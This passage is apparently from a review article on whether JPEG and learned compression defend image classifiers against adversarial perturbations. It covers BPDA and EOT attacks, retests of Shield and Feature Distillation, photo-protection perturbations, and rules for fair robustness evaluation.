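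Making fresh draws each time matters. Another defense randomly resized and padded its inputs. When its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, Inception-v3 kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran EOT over the full distribution and reduced accuracy to 0%, with a perturbation budget of about ε = 8. Shin and Song's ensemble is also a small fixed set, although its weights push it toward the worst case instead of the average.

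### The defenses of Guo and colleagues, and a retest

To attack the five transformations of Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues needed only EOT for random cropping, only BPDA with the identity for JPEG and reduced color depth, and both methods for total variance minimization and quilting. They tested the attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 random ImageNet images and a random target label for each. The strongest of these defenses had kept over 60% accuracy in its original tests at the smallest perturbation budget. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and produced the target label every time.

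That budget was a perturbation 0.01 times the length of the image. The paper's text gives the equivalent root-mean-square change per pixel value as 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its results table lists 0.005. Only the smaller number is possible, because the image's own root-mean-square value can't exceed 1, so the change can't exceed 0.01. The attack therefore changed a typical pixel value by about 1.3 steps out of 255.

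Athalye and colleagues say they could bypass each transformation separately, but their main text gives no separate figure for JPEG. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) ran BPDA against JPEG and five other preprocessing defenses, including Shield and Feature Distillation. They used 100 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5% for every defense except Feature Distillation, and the targeted attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

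This is direct evidence against plain JPEG, but the sample is small and the attack was allowed to make large changes. Qiu and colleagues took their limit of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) from the 2018 paper, apparently from the erroneous number in its text, which is ten times the correct value. Their attack stopped on each image as soon as it succeeded, so many images may have needed much smaller changes.

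Feature Distillation did better, with about 40% accuracy and less than 20% attack success after 50 rounds. It also alters the image much more than the others do, which makes the identity function a worse stand-in for it. Qiu and colleagues measured an average change in pixel values of 0.134, compared with 0.041 for Shield. Even so, their wider comparison lists Feature Distillation's accuracy at 10% once the attacker uses the full budget.

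Qiu and colleagues used this weakness of BPDA in their own defense, which applies Feature Distillation and then randomly distorts the image. It kept 58% accuracy against BPDA and EOT combined. They then tried ignoring the compression, running EOT on the distortion alone and checking whether each result still worked against the whole defense. After 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours, accuracy was down to 8%. They thought this attack required too much computation to be practical, but it shows that successful perturbations existed within the perturbation budget and that BPDA with the identity had failed to find them.

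### Protecting photographs with the same mathematics

Since then, people who want to protect personal photos have adopted these methods. DreamBooth, a technique for customizing image generators, can teach a generator someone's face from four to eight photos. A person can add a faint perturbation to their pictures before posting them, so that a generator trained on them learns the face badly. But social networks apply JPEG compression to uploads, which removes the perturbation. Security Boulevard's *GAP-Diff* (2025), a reposted conference abstract, warns that JPEG easily erases the existing protections and proposes a system that learns noise that withstands it.

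In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) combine real rounding in the forward pass, a slope of 1 in the backward pass, and EOT over JPEG qualities from 50 to 95. They start near quality 95 and gradually include lower ones, because heavy compression early on made the optimization unstable. They report a "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3% at ε = 8, but they tested only four images and measured the effect on a generator's denoising error instead of on finished fakes. They also believe they are the first to make perturbations survive JPEG by passing gradients through it, but Shin and Song did this in 2017.

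Their explanation is that gradients through the compression step carry information about which frequencies survive. But with a slope of 1, the quantization steps cancel out of the derivative, as they do in BPDA, so that information can come only from running the real compression in the forward pass.

Surviving JPEG may not be enough to protect photos online. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) notes that an earlier system, DF-RAP, already accounts for the compression used by social networks. But online photos often go through several changes in a row, such as resizing followed by color compression, and these sequences can seriously weaken the protection. EOT prepares a perturbation only for the transformations its designer included.

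## How should a compression defense be tested, and what do such tests find?

One successful attack within the stated limits is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. Athalye and colleagues wrote testing rules with this imbalance in mind, after examining nine defenses presented as robust to white-box attacks at a 2018 machine-learning conference. They found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

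### Rules for a fair test

Anyone testing a defense should state whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and training method, and whether the attacker knows the defense's random draws or only their distribution. They should also state whether the attacker may query the system. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and query access. They also reject artificial limits on computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand attack steps. A defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. By this rule, the 20 hours Qiu and colleagues needed to get through their own defense do not count in its favor.

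The claim should be specific enough for someone else to check, for example "90% accuracy at ε = 8 against an attacker with full white-box access". To check it, they need every setting of the defense, and preferably the code and the trained model.

The designers should then attack the finished defense using everything they know about it. If they change the defense in response, they need a new attack, much as developers need fresh test data after tuning a model on the old data.

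Finally, an image should count as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Fooled | Fooled | Correct | Correct | 50% |
| Attack B | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled | 50% |
| Either attack | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | 0% |

Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both can fool the classifier on every image. The tester should therefore count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, and report the share of images that pass, which here is 0%.

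### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing for lack of a usable gradient:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not succeed on every image.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
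5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

FGSM run through JPEG's real rounding step would show three of these signs. It returns the original image at every budget, so a larger budget doesn't help, and even an unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success. An attack that ignores the compression does far better, as Shin and Song's unaware attack did at quality 75.

The other two signs might not appear, because one-step and iterative attacks fail equally when the gradient is zero, and random noise within a small budget seldom fools a classifier. PGD can also hide the problem at a huge budget, where its random starting point is heavy noise that may fool the classifier without any gradient.

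### Shield, retested with its designers

In 2019, Cornelius and colleagues, including several of Shield's designers, tested Shield against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. Shield's majority vote has no useful gradient, so they averaged the four networks' raw scores. To handle the randomly compressed blocks, they passed the whole image through differentiable JPEG at each of Shield's four qualities and averaged over those too. They ran PGD for 20 steps at ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, targeting the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability.

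| What the attacker has | Shield's accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The architecture only, unaware of JPEG | 38.1% | 0% |
| The JPEG settings and four substitute networks | 21.4% | 0% |
| The whole defense | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The retest used a budget of ε = 16, four times that of Shield's main results, so it doesn't show how Shield would perform against a fully informed attacker at ε = 4. But the unaware attack used the same larger budget and left accuracy at 38.1%, so the further drop came from the attacker's knowledge of the defense and its weights.

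The choice of metric greatly affects how robust the defense appears. In their abstract, Cornelius and colleagues report only targeted success, which fell from 64.3% to 48.9% when they trained the four networks from scratch instead of deriving them all from one. The new networks' weights were less alike, and a perturbation was less likely to make them all predict the same label. Cornelius and colleagues present this as greater robustness, but accuracy was 2.2% with the new networks and 1.7% with the old ones.

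Against the original Shield, the attack missed its target on 357 images, but the classifier still mislabeled 340 of them. Accuracy is the better measure of whether the classifier still works. Targeted success matters if the attacker needs a particular outcome, such as impersonating one user of a login system.

Cornelius also found a fault in Shield's original test code, which cropped each image to its center before classifying it. The attacks had not accounted for this crop. Images that fooled another implementation with the same settings failed against the released one until Cornelius turned the cropping off. Further experiments showed that cropping contributed significantly to Shield's reported robustness, so the early results partly measure the effect of cropping rather than JPEG.

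### Two claims of 60%

*Feature Distillation* tries to choose JPEG's quantization steps so that rounding must remove the perturbation. A perturbation with a budget of ε can shift a frequency component by at most 8ε. If the step is larger than 16ε, that shift is less than half a step, so rounding restores any component that was already a multiple of the step.

Components of an ordinary photograph usually aren't multiples of the step. The paper therefore proposes compressing the image twice, once before an attacker can reach it and again before classification. Against attackers unaware of the defense, two passes averaged 91% accuracy on images that the undefended network had classified correctly, compared with 56% for a single pass. But the defender must control the image from the start, and the guarantee no longer holds once the budget exceeds a sixteenth of the step.

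The white-box test covered only the single-pass version. It ran BPDA for 100 steps against Inception-v3, with these results:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Feature Distillation, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

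The abstract claims about 60% accuracy against BPDA with a loss of about 1% on clean images, but no setting achieved both. The setting with 60% accuracy against BPDA lost four points on clean images. Another setting reduced that loss to one point, but its accuracy against BPDA was only 10%.

*Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) ran BPDA for 1,000 steps against Inception-v4. Feature Distillation kept 2% accuracy, and ordinary JPEG at quality 75 kept 1%. The paper doesn't state which of the three settings it used, and the network was different, so the extra steps may not explain all of Feature Distillation's drop.

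Zhang and Gao's own defense kept 60% in the same test. It combines a redesigned JPEG with five networks, four of which they had retrained on noisy images at different compression levels. An attacker could compute a gradient for each of the five branches and average them, as Cornelius and colleagues had done with Shield two years earlier. Zhang and Gao argue that BPDA would struggle to find one smooth function that imitates five different compression steps, but the averaging attack doesn't need one. They describe no such attack, so their 60% shows only that the ensemble withstood an attack not designed for it.

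### Plain JPEG in a 2025 test

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zürich, is the most thorough recent test of compression defenses. It passes images through JPEG or one of several learned compressors (neural networks that compress and rebuild images) before ResNet-50 classifies them. When the attacker ignored the compression, accuracy with JPEG was 65.68% at ε = 4, close to the 70.30% on clean images.

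Accuracy was much lower under adaptive attacks. It was 18.70% under BPDA with the identity function and 8.72% under PGD through differentiable JPEG. The strongest attack, BPDA with a stand-in network trained to imitate the compressor, reduced it to 5.19%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, accuracy fell from 36.86% under the unaware attack to 0.88% under the best adaptive one.

Even 5.19% is probably too high. Räber and colleagues report the best single attack for each defense rather than the best attack for each image, and they gave PGD only 10 steps by default. When PGD through differentiable JPEG ran for 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, the figure was 0.26%.

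They also retested repeated JPEG compression, which their earlier work had presented as a stronger defense. After 50 rounds of compression, accuracy at ε = 8 was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds. It fell to 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round, because the extra rounds had mostly hidden the gradient.

### Compressors that invent realistic detail

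Some of the learned compressors did better than JPEG. At strong compression, a compressor can either leave areas smooth where detail was lost or add plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. Räber and colleagues call the second behavior realism, and tested two compressors, MRIC and CRDR, whose realism the user can adjust. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior, and ELIC was available only in a low-realism version.

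| Compressor | Clean | Best adaptive attack, ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
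| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

Räber and colleagues argue that this robustness is real because the more realistic compressors don't behave like a defense with a hidden gradient. Hyperprior does behave like one. PGD through its own gradients left accuracy at about 78% even at ε = 16 with 400 steps, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made the attack slightly more effective. But the unaware attack cut accuracy to 48.76% at ε = 4, and BPDA with the stand-in network cut it to under 1%.

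With high-realism CRDR, by contrast, accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, down to 1.30% at ε = 16 after 400 steps. At ε = 4, attacks on it also work better with true gradients than with the stand-in network's gradients. The classifier's error surface around attacked images was no rougher with high realism than with low realism, so realism doesn't seem to be hiding the gradient.

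This is good evidence, but it does not rule out gradient hiding. Both CRDR surfaces were about six times as uneven as the classifier's alone. At ε = 16, attacks using the stand-in network worked better than those using the true gradients, which Räber and colleagues acknowledge as a sign of some masking. Realism is also not the whole explanation. ELIC kept more accuracy than the more realistic HiFiC at ε = 4, and turning up CRDR's realism raised its clean accuracy by almost 16 points, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the attack.

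The attacks were also fairly weak. When Räber and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 400, high-realism CRDR fell from 36.10% to 19.22% at ε = 4. Most of the drop came within the first 100 steps, so going beyond 400 would probably make little difference, though a different attack might. Low-realism CRDR fell to 7.68%, so high realism still had an advantage. The 39.0% for MRIC is less reliable because MRIC was tested only against 10-step PGD-type attacks.

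### A sticker on a robot's gripper

JPEG kept more of its effect in a recent test on robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) placed a small adversarial patch over the gripper in the robot's wrist-camera view. The patch covers about 2% of the image, but its pixels can take any value rather than staying within a small ε budget. In simulation, it made one model fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

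At JPEG quality 50, a patch made without accounting for compression succeeded 2% of the time. When Tae and Lee included JPEG in the optimization, the success rate rose to 28.7%. They consider JPEG a partial mitigation that requires no retraining, and do not present it as a general defense.

That is a fair reading of the numbers, but 28.7% is only a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. Tae and Lee report one adaptive result, at one quality, and don't explain how they got a gradient through the rounding step. Protection also varied by task. On a set of longer tasks, even the patch built without knowledge of the defense succeeded 16% to 21% of the time at JPEG quality 10.

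Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same testing fault in other kinds of defense and in models that had seemed naturally robust, including these robot models. Tae and Lee attribute the robot models' apparent robustness largely to attacks that ignored how the models generate movements.

### Perturbations added after compression

All these defenses are designed for attacks that happen before compression. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels, a ResNet-18 had 45.86% accuracy when they applied FGSM before JPEG, and 8.46% when they applied it to the compressed image.

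Much of this difference is unsurprising, because nothing removes the perturbation in the second case. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that compression itself leaves an image closer to the decision boundary and therefore easier to attack. They sampled points around 100 images and found that the region with the correct label shrank as JPEG quality fell.

Their attack results support the stronger claim less clearly. The paper gives the accuracy under plain FGSM as 23.4% in the text but 10.03% in a table, and the second figure would leave a gap of less than two points. Plain PGD left the same network with 0.01% accuracy, while compressing before running PGD left 4.73%, the opposite of amplification. The order still matters in practice, because compression by a phone or a social network gives no protection against someone who alters the image afterwards, unless the classifier's owner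 compresses it again.

### JPEG as one cheap layer

Defenders can accept all these results and still argue for JPEG as one layer of defense among several. It is fast, works with any classifier and needs no retraining, and it can preserve most of the classifier's accuracy against attackers who don't know about it. Cornelius and colleagues add that an owner can keep a network's weights secret by running it on a remote server. In their tests, no attacker without access to Shield's weights could make Shield output a chosen label.

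But the use of JPEG is hard to keep secret. Cornelius and colleagues themselves note that there are few enough known defenses for an attacker to try them one by one. Attackers who knew the JPEG settings but not the weights still reduced Shield's accuracy from 63.3% to 21.4%, which is enough for anyone who only wants the classifier to fail. JPEG also lowers accuracy on clean images. In one test by Räber and colleagues, a single round of compression reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.64% to 71.54%.

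Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, and it can be weaker. Räber and colleagues added high-realism CRDR to 11 leading classifiers that already had defenses of their own. Accuracy at ε = 4 fell by 3.9 to 6 points for all 11, and clean accuracy fell too. The compressor may discard features that these networks rely on, or the networks may have adapted too closely to the kind of noise PGD produces. Räber and colleagues did not repeat the test with plain JPEG, so JPEG's effect on an already robust classifier could be smaller or larger.
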